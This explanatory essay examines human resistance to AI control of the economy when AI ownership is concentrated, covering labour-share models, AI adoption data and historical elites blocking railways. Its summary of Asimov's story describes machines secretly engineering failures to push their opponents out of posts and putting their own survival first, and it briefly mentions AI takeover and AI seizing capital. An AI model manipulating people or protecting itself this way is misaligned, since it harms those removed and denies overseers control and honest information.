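# Human resistance to machine control of the economy when ownership of AI is concentrated

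## What machine control of the economy means and who might resist it

Machine control of the economy means that AI systems make most decisions about production, investment, prices and hiring, regardless of who legally owns the firms and the machines. No country's economy works this way today. However, several companies are trying to build transformative AI, which is AI that can do every economically valuable task without human help, and a small number of people might own it. An AI owner is a person, firm or state that legally owns AI systems or the computing hardware that runs them. If a few AI owners held most of the machines that produce things, many people outside that group would have reason to resist. Some of the owners might also resist once machines were making their decisions for them.

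80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes a common form of the worry in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*. Big projects have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, and whoever leads such a project has to persuade those people that it is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce could skip that step. Nobody knows whether or when this will be possible across the whole economy. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it could automate all human occupations by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between the answers is a reason not to rely on either date.

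### Title, income and the right to decide

Capital means assets that produce income, such as land, buildings, machines, computing hardware and shares in firms. Ownership of capital has three parts. Legal title lets the owner sell the asset or borrow against it. The right to income is a claim on what the asset earns. The right to decide is authority over what the asset does from day to day.

Legal title to a company, its profit and control of its operations can belong to different people. The founder of Tern, an invented delivery company, owns every share, takes the profit and runs the vans herself. When she retires, she puts the shares into a trust. The trustee now holds legal title, her two children receive the profit, and a hired manager decides on routes, prices and staff. Families often make such arrangements, and they work tolerably well because the trustee can dismiss the manager.

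Then the manager buys an AI system that sets prices, plans routes and picks which drivers to hire. For the first few months he checks its proposals, but he notices that Tern usually loses money when he overrules the system, so he stops checking. The system now makes the decisions, though no shares have changed hands and no contract gives it any authority. The trustee can still tell the manager to switch it off, but if nobody at Tern remembers how to plan the routes, switching it off would also stop the vans.

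The children's income can shrink just as quietly. Suppose Tern earns £1 million a year before it pays for the system. If the fee is £100,000, the children receive £900,000. If the supplier knows that Tern cannot manage without the system and raises the fee to £400,000, the children receive £600,000. Their legal claim on the profit has not changed, so a share register would not show the loss.

### Objecting to the owners, objecting to the machines

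People who dislike what has happened at Tern may have different objections. One driver thinks the profits should go to the staff. If the staff owned the shares, he would happily let the machine go on planning his routes. Another driver does not want to take orders from a machine, whoever owns the shares. Taxes, profit-sharing or a change of owner would address his complaint, but hers calls for a human veto or an off switch. Public argument about AI often treats these complaints as the same, and a policy that satisfies one driver can do nothing for the other.

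80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes between a small group of people seizing power with AI systems that obey them and AI systems seizing power for themselves. It ranks takeover by AI systems as the most pressing problem, and it thinks some of the same dynamics could lead to either outcome. However, the remedies can conflict. Making an AI system more obedient reduces the danger from the system itself, but if it obeys only its owner, the change may also remove a check on the owner, who no longer needs the consent of human staff.

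### Four groups that might resist

Owners of assets other than AI, such as landowners and older industrial firms, could lose income and political standing to AI owners, and they can withhold sites, supplies and political support. AI owners could lose control of their own systems and part of the return on them, and they can withhold hardware, electricity and money. Governments could lose revenue and the power to enforce their decisions, and they can withhold permits, public contracts and court and police protection of property. People with little capital could lose their wages and the leverage of being needed, and they can withhold their work, spending, votes and obedience.

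The groups overlap. A government that owns data centres is also an AI owner, and a nurse whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company has a small stake on both sides.

80,000 Hours thinks the greatest danger for ordinary citizens is that governments may no longer need what citizens could withhold, such as their work and taxes. Governments now have selfish reasons to look after their people, because happier and healthier people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would lose much of this incentive. Elections might continue, but 80,000 Hours doubts that they would have much influence if the economy changed several times over between elections.

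80,000 Hours expects the people who are powerful today to fight hard to stay powerful, and most of them would lose from an extreme concentration of power in somebody else's hands. Competition among AI companies could also keep capable systems within reach of many people, which would leave less to resist. But even people with a shared interest in resisting have to understand what is happening and act together in time, and 80,000 Hours warns that very fast change, or deliberate deception by those who stand to gain, could prevent them.

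### Asimov's Machines

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) imagined the world economy of 2052 under the direction of four giant computers, the Machines, one for each region of the Earth. The Machines obey the First Law of Robotics, a built-in rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They have no police or army, but managers feed them data and generally follow their answers because the answers are good. War, famine and unemployment have ended.

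Then small things go wrong. World Steel makes 20,000 long tons too many, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, the mercury mines at Almaden produce too little and a food plant at Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, tours the regions to find out why. Experts tell him that the Machines cannot err and that nobody can feed them false data, so he concludes that some managers receive correct answers and ignore them. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of factory heads and directors who hate to be "the Machine's office-boy". He thinks they want to destroy public faith in the Machines and take power in the confusion. He plans to outlaw the Society and remove its members from every responsible post.

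Susan Calvin, an expert on the behaviour of robots, tells him that the plan will fail. She argues that a Machine can treat disobedience as data and allow for it in its next answer. If, for example, the best output is 100 tons and a director always makes 10% more than the Machine advises, the Machine advises 90.9 tons and gets its 100. In general, for a habitual excess of *d*, it advises the best quantity divided by 1 + *d*. The method depends on the habit being predictable. It would fail with a director who tossed a coin to choose between making 10% too much and 10% too little, because no single piece of advice could produce the right output in both cases.

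Calvin then reverses Byerley's theory. She believes the Machines caused the small failures themselves to ease their opponents out of important jobs. She reasons that they now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and that they protect themselves first because humanity would suffer most from their loss. They remove their opponents gently. Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, loses it to a more efficient competitor and takes a lesser job there. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, quits after an error in his calculations causes a cave-in.

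Some details favour her reading over Byerley's. Villafranca insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. The regional official finds it odd that the Machine never warned Vrasayana to modernise. Byerley objects that she is guessing, and she admits it. The Machine had answered only, "The matter admits of no explanation," when Byerley gave it the steel figures.

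Byerley also calls the question of who owns the means of production "obsolescent", because any owner could use them only as the Machines direct. Asimov's plot gives some reason to doubt this. The Northern company that controls the Almaden mines is selling them to a group of Spaniards, and the European official is relieved because she trusts Spaniards, but not Northerners, to follow the Machine. If a change of owner affects whether a mine follows the Machine's advice, ownership still matters.

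People in the story also keep some leverage. Cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, and because they cannot explain how they do it, nobody can program the skill into a Machine. The official who runs the Tropics says his region could manage without its Machine, though less well and less quickly.

### What decides a case

The outcome in Asimov's world depends on who has a motive to resist, who has the means, what resisters stand to lose, and whether most people want to join them. Pride and ambition give the directors a motive, and running the factories gives them the means, so even a few of them can worry a world government. They lose their posts one after another for resisting. Most people have no wish to join them, since the Machines have brought peace and steady work. If the Machines had brought mass unemployment, the Society might have recruited many people besides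 directors.

Measures against resistance can also harm people who take no part in it. Byerley concedes that his ban on the Society would mean giving up some civil liberties.

Asimov's Machines act only to serve humanity, and nobody in the story grows rich from owning them. The story is about resistance to machines, so it offers little help in understanding resistance to the people who own them. Real AI systems have owners who expect a return, and no First Law guarantees that the systems will serve everyone else.

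### How far AI runs the economy in late 2026

In late 2026, spending on AI is very large and its use is fairly common, but it controls little on its own. American investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual pace of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first official estimates, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Much of the hardware comes from abroad, and gross domestic product counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, reported an estimate that the imports took about 1.5 percentage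 points off annual growth of 4.3%, and treated this as a sign that AI was holding the economy back, which leaves out the offsetting investment.

About a quarter of American firms use AI. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used it in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the results published by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a consistent range of 17% to 20% from December to May. The newest figure, 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, comes from a different question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the software developer Willison (2026), explains that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" from 19 October,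 with a note that this used to be called AI. In Willison's averages to early October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

Other counts are far higher, mostly because they cover different groups. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but the data come from firms that use Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses that had been through its own training programme used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Employees also use AI without any decision by the firm. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

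None of these numbers measures control. A firm counts as a user whether AI drafts its newsletters or sets its prices, so the more telling evidence concerns depth:

- In the Goldman Sachs survey only 15% of the businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Among those that used AI at all, 18% used agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).
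- Just 6% of small-business workers who use AI say that they automate workflows with minimal human involvement, in a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation that MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes.
- Larger organisations have gone further. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a McKinsey survey, gives 40% for the share of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue who report scaling up AI agents, against about 20% of all respondents.

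Effects on employment were small at the start of 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 66% of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks and that 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Use has grown since then, so both figures may be out of date. Over roughly the same months, researchers surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for the National Bureau of Economic Research. According to *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article in the Japanese outlet @IT, 69% of those firms used AI in some form, but the executives themselves used it for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and 28% of them did not use it at all.

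## How income moves from workers to AI owners

AI can shift income towards its owners even if nobody loses a job. If a firm earns 50% more after it buys an AI system, and its wage bill stays the same, the extra money goes to the firm's owners and the system's supplier. Economists measure such shifts with the labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work. Most of the rest is income from capital.

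The American labour share has been falling since about 2000, according to Noahpinion's *Roundup 86*. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that capital's share has recently reached as much as 44% in American businesses outside farming, which leaves about 56% for labour. Capital's share in rich countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. In the American economy as a whole, capital's share is lower and has changed less.

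Some of the decline in the labour share may be due to how income is measured. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* that official figures may count some of business owners' earnings from work as capital income. A dentist who owns her practice and takes her pay as profit could lower the measured labour share without any change in who does the work. Even a real decline need not leave workers poorer. If national income grows from 100 to 150 and workers' income grows from 60 to 75, their share falls from 60% to 50% but their income rises by a quarter.

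The effect of AI is hard to see in these numbers. The American labour share began to fall two decades before firms had any AI agents, though Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling share the "surefire marker" of their adoption. Comparisons between places are more useful. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a finding by Minniti and colleagues that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions, and offers a model of where the trend could end.

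### Complements and substitutes

More machines can raise the labour share or lower it, depending on whether they complement workers or substitute for them. At Tern, the invented delivery company, ordinary vans complement drivers. If Tern has five drivers and buys a sixth van, the van stands idle until Tern finds a sixth driver, who can therefore ask for good pay. Self-driving vans substitute for drivers. Tern can keep buying them to deliver more parcels without hiring anyone, so its drivers gain no bargaining power.

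Economists use a stricter test, calling an input a complement to the other inputs if its share of income falls as it becomes more plentiful, and a substitute if its share rises. The share falls when the input's price drops proportionally more than its quantity grows.

Trammell and Patel argue that capital and labour have been complements so far. Hammers lose value when there are not enough hands to use them, so as rich people accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Inequality that came from saving therefore tended to correct itself. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that capital has long been a good substitute for labour, but Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that contradicts him, at least for the United States. However, they expect him to be right about the future, because robots and AI would do the work that capital has needed people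 for.

### The production model

The model of Growiec and colleagues has three inputs. Physical capital, *K*, covers buildings and machines of every kind, including computing hardware and robots. *H* is human cognitive work, and *AI* is the cognitive work that software does. Output, *Y*, is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

*G* adds up human and AI thinking into a total amount of cognitive work, *S*. *F* then combines *S* with physical capital. A machine needs instructions from a person or an AI system, and instructions achieve nothing without a machine to carry them out, so physical capital and cognitive work are complements. People and AI can be either. Growiec and colleagues suggest this form for *G*:

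S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work and ω is the substitution parameter. If ω is below 0, people and AI are complements, and AI remains a tool. If ω is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, and AI can do all the essential thinking alone.

Growiec and colleagues do not put numbers into the model, so the figures here are only an illustration. With equal weights and human work fixed at 1, the human share of cognitive income is 1/(1 + AI^ω) if people and AI each earn what they add to output. When ω is 0.5, people receive 76% of this income if AI is 0.1, 50% if it is 1 and 9% if it is 100. When ω is −1, the same growth in AI raises the human share from 9% to 50% and then to 99%.

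To bring in physical capital, suppose that *F* has the same form with equal weights and a parameter of −1, that *K* stays at 1, and that people and AI are substitutes with ω at 0.5. Total income then divides as follows:

| Amount of AI | Physical capital | AI software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% | 0.3% |

AI software's share of income rises at first because it takes over work from people. Later there is far more thinking available than machines to act on it, so another robot or data centre is worth a great deal while another copy of the software is worth almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect the income share of hardware such as computers and robots to rise towards 100%, and the shares of both people and AI software to fall towards zero.

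The result depends on AI growing faster than hardware. That does not fit well with Growiec and colleagues' other assumption that physical capital and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run. If they did, physical capital would keep 50% of income in the illustration, and when AI reached 100, software would get about 45% and people about 5%. People lose most of their share in both versions, but the winners own data centres and robots in the first, while many of them own software in the second.

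Wages are even more sensitive to the supply of hardware. As AI grows from 1 to 100 in the table, people's total pay falls by about 98%. If physical capital grew as fast as cognitive work, their pay would instead rise to 5.5 times its starting level, even though their share of income would shrink from 25% to about 5%.

Economists have found that automation could either raise or lower wages in other settings. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy, wages peak at one particular labour share for any given ratio of capital to labour. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering the share. They argue that a falling share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Paul Krugman recalls that the English economist David Ricardo came to believe that the machinery of the Industrial Revolution could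 lower wages while output rose. Economists still debate whether it did.

### Why capital is more concentrated than skill

If nearly all income came from capital, most people's income would depend on how much capital they owned. Growiec and colleagues point out that everybody has exactly one brain. Education and talent make some people's work more valuable, but nobody can buy more brains or leave them to their children, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on.

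The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues take their American figures from Trammell and Patel: 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. The original essay contains all three, but they are not equally firm:

- Trammell and Patel first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report. They changed it to 0.75 in January 2026 after the report had gone offline, and Trammell suspects that the old figure was an error.
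- The figure for shares is their own estimate. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the bottom half own 1%. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the coefficient would be 0.90. Trammell and Patel say that this is not a lower bound, but they are too cautious. Evening out the holdings within a group can only reduce the coefficient, so with these group shares the true figure cannot be below 0.90.

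If everyone held the same mix of assets, a rise in capital's share of income to 100% would raise the Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect an even higher number because people hold different mixes of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half, about half of wealth is property, usually a home, and a cheap house in Kansas City would not be useful for automated production.

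Ordinary savers also have little access to young AI companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and it is mostly founders, early employees and large investors who can buy into them while they grow fastest. Trammell and Patel think inequality would keep growing if the rich go on saving more and earning higher returns than everyone else, because extra capital would no longer raise wages or lower returns.

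The owners may also live abroad. In the model, a country that rents its hardware and AI from foreigners can look more equal than before, because its citizens receive less of the capital income that would have made their incomes more unequal, but their total income is also lower.

### Work that might stay human

The labour share need not collapse if some essential tasks still require people. When Growiec and colleagues model this case, workers move into the tasks that machines cannot do, and spending shifts towards those tasks because everything else has become cheap. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, so concerts become expensive relative to factory goods. In the model, AI software's share of income rises for a while and then falls back towards zero, and people keep a substantial share.

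Trammell and Patel accept the logic, and even think that the labour share could rise under these conditions, but they doubt that the conditions would last. The more people earn from the remaining tasks, the more money a company can make by automating those tasks. This argument is strong for tasks that are merely difficult, but much weaker where customers are paying specifically for a human.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson defends human work in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He thinks people will still want human company and things made by humans even when AI can do every job, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also points to farming, where most of the old jobs disappeared and people found new kinds of work. The comparison is weaker for transformative AI because, by definition, it could also do the new jobs, which tractors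 could not.

Trammell and Patel reply that "full automation" in their sense allows some human singers and footballers to remain, as long as machine-made alternatives are good enough that people do not shift most of their spending to the human versions. Nobody knows whether people would make that shift. Trammell returns to the question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, noting that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model once automation goes far enough. That agreement is weak evidence if the models all leave out people's preference for human work.

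Even a strong preference for human work might not protect the labour share if owners save most of their income. If a tenth of consumer spending goes to human performers, carers and teachers, but owners reinvest so much that consumption is only 20% of national income, the labour share is 2%. These workers might still be well paid by today's standards, but they would own very little of the economy.

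### Competition among AI firms

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Growiec and colleagues expect AI to create such monopolies, because training a leading model is very expensive and a firm can then run copies on all the hardware it can get. Vipra and Korinek had already argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman consider parts of the AI supply chain to be monopolies or oligopolies already.

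Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that companies can catch up with the leading AI developer for far less than the leader spent. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the low cost possible, but they argue that others can now copy the result. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months.

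They also don't think that a large number of users gives a firm a lasting advantage. Each new user makes a social network more valuable to the other users, but AI firms now improve their models mainly by having them practise on hard problems with checkable answers, and user data contributes little to that.

The market has so far behaved more as Goldstein and Salib describe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each plausibly had the best model at some point in the past few years. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also found fierce competition. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an account of their work, reports that some observers thought the leading firms barely covered their running costs.

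Korinek and Vipra still see forces that could end the competition. The summary *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* describes one of them, a feedback loop in which a firm with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster, so its lead grows. If the loop became strong enough, the cheap imitation that Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on would matter much less.

Goldstein and Salib illustrate their view with a scenario for 2045. The world economy has grown by 10% a year to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of it and take in $10 trillion each. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each makes $100 billion in profit, and together they keep about 0.06% of world output. Goldstein and Salib think that such a world might have less wealth inequality than ours.

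But the four companies also spend $39.6 trillion, largely on electricity and computing, and that money is income for their suppliers. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a chip maker or another supplier with market power could capture the gains. In the production model, suppliers can gain even without a monopoly, because owners of scarce hardware earn a high return in a competitive market too. Software firms can therefore earn very little while the labour share still falls. Competition lowers prices, which helps anyone with money to spend, but people whose only income was a wage might not have much.

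### Whether property law would survive

All of these forecasts assume that owners can still collect their income. According to Slashdot's summary of his essay, Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate the economy while property law stays the same. RDCO's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), another summary of the essay, says that AI that could do everything would probably not obey today's property law. Thompson considers an AI catastrophe more likely than a world in which a few people hoard all the capital.

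Trammell and Patel mostly set this possibility aside. Growiec and colleagues include it in scenarios where AI systems keep the income they earn or seize all physical capital. They leave outright seizure out of their comparison of policies because no tax or transfer would matter after it. Thompson's doubt is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts about which families will be rich in a hundred years. It should not reassure workers, because an AI system that ignored the owners' claims would have no obvious reason to pay wages.

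## When owners of land and older capital block new machines

Many owners of land, factories and power stations have influence over governments, and those who stand to lose from AI could use that influence to block it, meaning to stop people from adopting it. In the early nineteenth century, the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed railways and factories, while those of Britain let industry grow. A group that controls the government seems to have little reason to block a technology that raises output, since it could tax the extra output.

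*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) describes a "political replacement effect", in which those in power block a useful technology because adopting it makes them more likely to lose power. In principle, the people who gain from the technology could promise to compensate them. However, a group that has lost power cannot enforce that promise, so it may prefer to prevent the change.

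### The ruler's choice

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler taxes the citizens of a country, and there is always a rival who could take over. Each period has four steps:

1. The ruler adopts a new technology or blocks it. Adoption costs nothing and multiplies output by α, a number greater than 1.
2. Everyone learns what it would cost the country to replace the ruler. The cost is partly a matter of luck, and it is negative if the ruler is so incompetent that the country would gain from his removal alone.
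3. The citizens keep the ruler or replace him. A new ruler always adopts the technology.
4. Whoever is in power collects a fixed share of output as tax. A ruler who has lost power gets nothing from then on.

The ruler's security depends on two more numbers. The incumbency advantage, μ, is the average cost of replacing a ruler who has adopted the technology, as a fraction of current output. The average cost of replacing a ruler who has blocked it is γμ, where γ is at least 1. So γ measures how much adoption erodes the advantage, and if γ is 2, adoption halves it. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 below the average to 0.5 above it.

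If the ruler has adopted the technology, the citizens already have it, so they replace him only if the cost of replacing him is negative, and he survives with probability 0.5 + μ. If he has blocked it, a new ruler would raise output by α − 1, so they replace him whenever the cost is below that gain, and he survives with probability 0.5 + γμ − (α − 1).

Tax revenue grows with output, so staying in power is worth α times as much after adoption. The ruler therefore blocks the technology if

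0.5 + γμ − (α − 1) > α(0.5 + μ)

Collecting the terms in μ and dividing by μ gives

γ > α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ

This formula holds when both survival probabilities are between 0 and 1, which requires μ < 0.5 and γμ ≤ α − 0.5. If γμ is larger, a ruler who blocks is certain to survive, and he blocks only if α(0.5 + μ) < 1.

Suppose a technology raises output by 5%, so α is 1.05, and μ is 0.2 and γ is 2. The ruler survives with probability 0.70 if he adopts and 0.85 if he blocks. Adoption is worth 1.05 × 0.70 = 0.735 to him, which is less than the 0.85 he gets from blocking, so he blocks. If the technology raised output by 30%, blocking it would make the citizens angrier, and his chance of surviving if he blocked would fall to 0.60. Adoption would be worth 1.3 × 0.70 = 0.91, so he would adopt. He switches from blocking to adopting when the gain reaches about 12%.

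A more secure ruler is not always more willing to adopt. The next table keeps the gain at 5% and γ at 2, and changes only the incumbency advantage:

| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Survival if he adopts | Survival if he blocks | Value of adopting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 0.525 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 85% | 0.735 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.05 | Adopts |

With these numbers, the ruler blocks the new technology when his advantage, μ, is between about 0.08 and 0.45, where he is fairly secure but could lose his position if he adopted it. A ruler with no advantage adopts it because the citizens would be more likely to throw him out if he refused, and a ruler with an advantage of 0.5 adopts it because nobody can remove him either way.

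None of this would happen if γ were 1, because adoption would then never make the ruler less secure. Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons why it might:

- The technology may enrich a rival group, which can spend its new wealth on a bid for power.
- It may cause unrest in unexpected places. If a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and knows which two of his ten provinces are restless, he can send 500 to each. If he no longer knows where trouble will start, he can station only 100 in each province.
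- The ruler has survived so far because he is good at governing the country as it is. He may be much worse at governing the country that the technology creates.

### When the gain is very large

A ruler in this model never blocks a technology that doubles output. As long as his incumbency advantage is not negative, he stays in power after adoption with probability at least 0.5, so adoption is worth at least 2 × 0.5 = 1. Blocking is worth at most 1, even if it makes him completely safe. Transformative AI might multiply output many times, so the basic model implies that even rulers who fear losing power would welcome it.

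That conclusion is much weaker if the ruler has income that does not grow with the technology. Acemoglu and Robinson add such income in a later version of the model, thinking of the rents that landlords drew from serfs. Suppose a ruler receives 10 from taxes and 90 from rents, and a technology that doubles output would cut his chance of staying in power from 90% to 60%. Counting one period's income, adoption is worth 60% of 110, or 66, while blocking is worth 90% of 100, or 90. Doubling the country's output would raise his income by only a tenth, so he would not accept much risk of losing power for it. An educated workforce makes him more willing to adopt the technology, because it increases tax revenue from industry relative to the rents.

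The minimum survival chance of one half could also be wrong for AI. In a hypothetical case outside Acemoglu and Robinson's model, AI would multiply output by ten but leave the ruling group only a 5% chance of keeping power, compared with 90% if it blocked AI. Adoption would be worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the group and blocking would be worth 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the group would block. At these odds, AI would have to multiply output by more than 18 for the group to prefer adopting it.

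The 5% might be realistic if AI owners could outspend the government and supplied the systems that its army and tax offices depended on. The 90% is harder to believe at first, because citizens in the original model would tolerate a ruler who denied them a tenfold gain only if replacing him cost more than nine times current output. But in that model, all citizens share in the gain. In the production model of Growiec and colleagues, output can rise while people's pay collapses.

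If citizens expected no benefit from AI, they would have no reason to punish a ruler for blocking it. The term α − 1 would drop out of the formula for his chance of survival, and with μ at 0.2 and γ at 2 he would survive with probability 0.9, however large the gain in output. Citizens who expected to lose their wages might even support him. Older elites may therefore find allies against AI more easily when its ownership is more concentrated.

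### Railways and the fear of revolution

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) reports that in 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway track, Britain had 9,797 km and Germany had 5,856 km. The Habsburg Empire, which later became Austria-Hungary, had 1,357 km, and Russia had 501 km.

Tsar Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, faced an attempted coup at the start of his reign. His government feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, turned down railway proposals on the grounds that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas, but a short line to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837 and the state's line from St Petersburg to Moscow opened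 in 1851. The tsar therefore allowed railways where they suited him, and he obstructed industry more than he banned it.

In Austria, Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His officials opposed large factories and wanted to keep people on the land. The policy continued under his successor until the revolution of 1848. After that, the government freed the peasants and began to promote industry.

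Landowners also dominated politics in Britain, but they did not resist the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the landowners' security. The House of Lords protected their interests until the early twentieth century, and they gave up power slowly through a series of reforms. Many had also invested in trade, so they could gain from industry.

The Junkers, the landed nobility of Prussia, were more hostile at first and opposed factories in the east of the country because they feared socialism. From the 1850s they allied themselves with industrialists, in what became known as the coalition of iron and rye. The new German constitution gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the upper house, enough for its conservative elite to stop laws it disliked. After the 1870s the Junkers used their influence to get tariffs on imported food, which protected their income from some of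 the effects of industrialisation. They could accept factories because they still had the power to make others compensate them.

The United States followed the other route to adoption, electoral competition. Outside the South, it had no landed aristocracy like Europe's, and 56% of adult white men voted in the 1828 presidential election. Politicians who obstructed popular improvements risked defeat, and the federal and state governments heavily subsidised railways.

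These cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it because nobody measured μ or γ in any of the countries. Acemoglu and Robinson infer from the history that Britain's elite was very secure and Russia's only fairly secure, although a tsar who appointed every minister himself could easily look more secure. They acknowledge the need for proper measures of political competition and call their explanations for the differences between countries speculative.

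The British case is also weaker evidence about lost power than it seems. Real land rents and prices rose in the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s. British landowners may have accepted industry in its early decades simply because they were getting richer.

The timing of change is better evidence. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and its new tsar, Alexander II, concluded that a backward economy had left the country exposed. He built railways, freed the serfs and brought in a Western legal system, and industry grew quickly. This suggests that government policy had been a serious obstacle, though it doesn't prove that the policy came from fear of losing power. That fear was reasonable, since industrial workers went on strike in 1902 and 1903 and a revolution followed in 1905.

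### Foreign threats

The Crimean War illustrates another part of the model. A ruler who keeps his country poor may protect himself from his own citizens but leave the country open to invasion. Suppose μ is 0.2 and γ is 2 again, and a technology would raise output by 10%. Without a foreign threat, adoption is worth 1.1 × 0.70 = 0.77 to the ruler and blocking is worth 0.80, so he blocks. Now suppose a stronger neighbour may invade, and the country escapes invasion with probability 0.50 if he blocks and 0.55 if he adopts. Adoption is then worth 0.77 × 0.55, or about 0.42, and blocking is worth 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40, so he adopts.

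The threat does not change every decision. If the technology raised output by only 5%, the ruler would still block it.

Japan's rulers had restricted foreign trade for two centuries when an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. They then reduced both dangers by industrialising while protecting their own position. Much of the new industry went to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government, and the constitution reserved most of the upper house for the ruling elite.

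A government that fears a foreign rival with better AI has a similar reason to let its own AI firms grow, even if they might one day become more powerful than the government. If the two countries agreed to hold back, both would be under less pressure, but elites who wanted to block AI for their own benefit could also do so more safely.

### Lost profits or lost power

Other economists explain blocking by lost earnings rather than a fear of losing power. In *Choosing Not To Grow*, Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992) model a democracy in which people's skills are specific to a technology. People live for three periods and must work with a technology for two of them to become managers in the third. Managers earn more when more young workers join them, and a newer technology would draw those workers away. Managers and people training to be managers therefore vote to tax new technologies out of existence.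 The young and the unskilled old tend to vote for growth.

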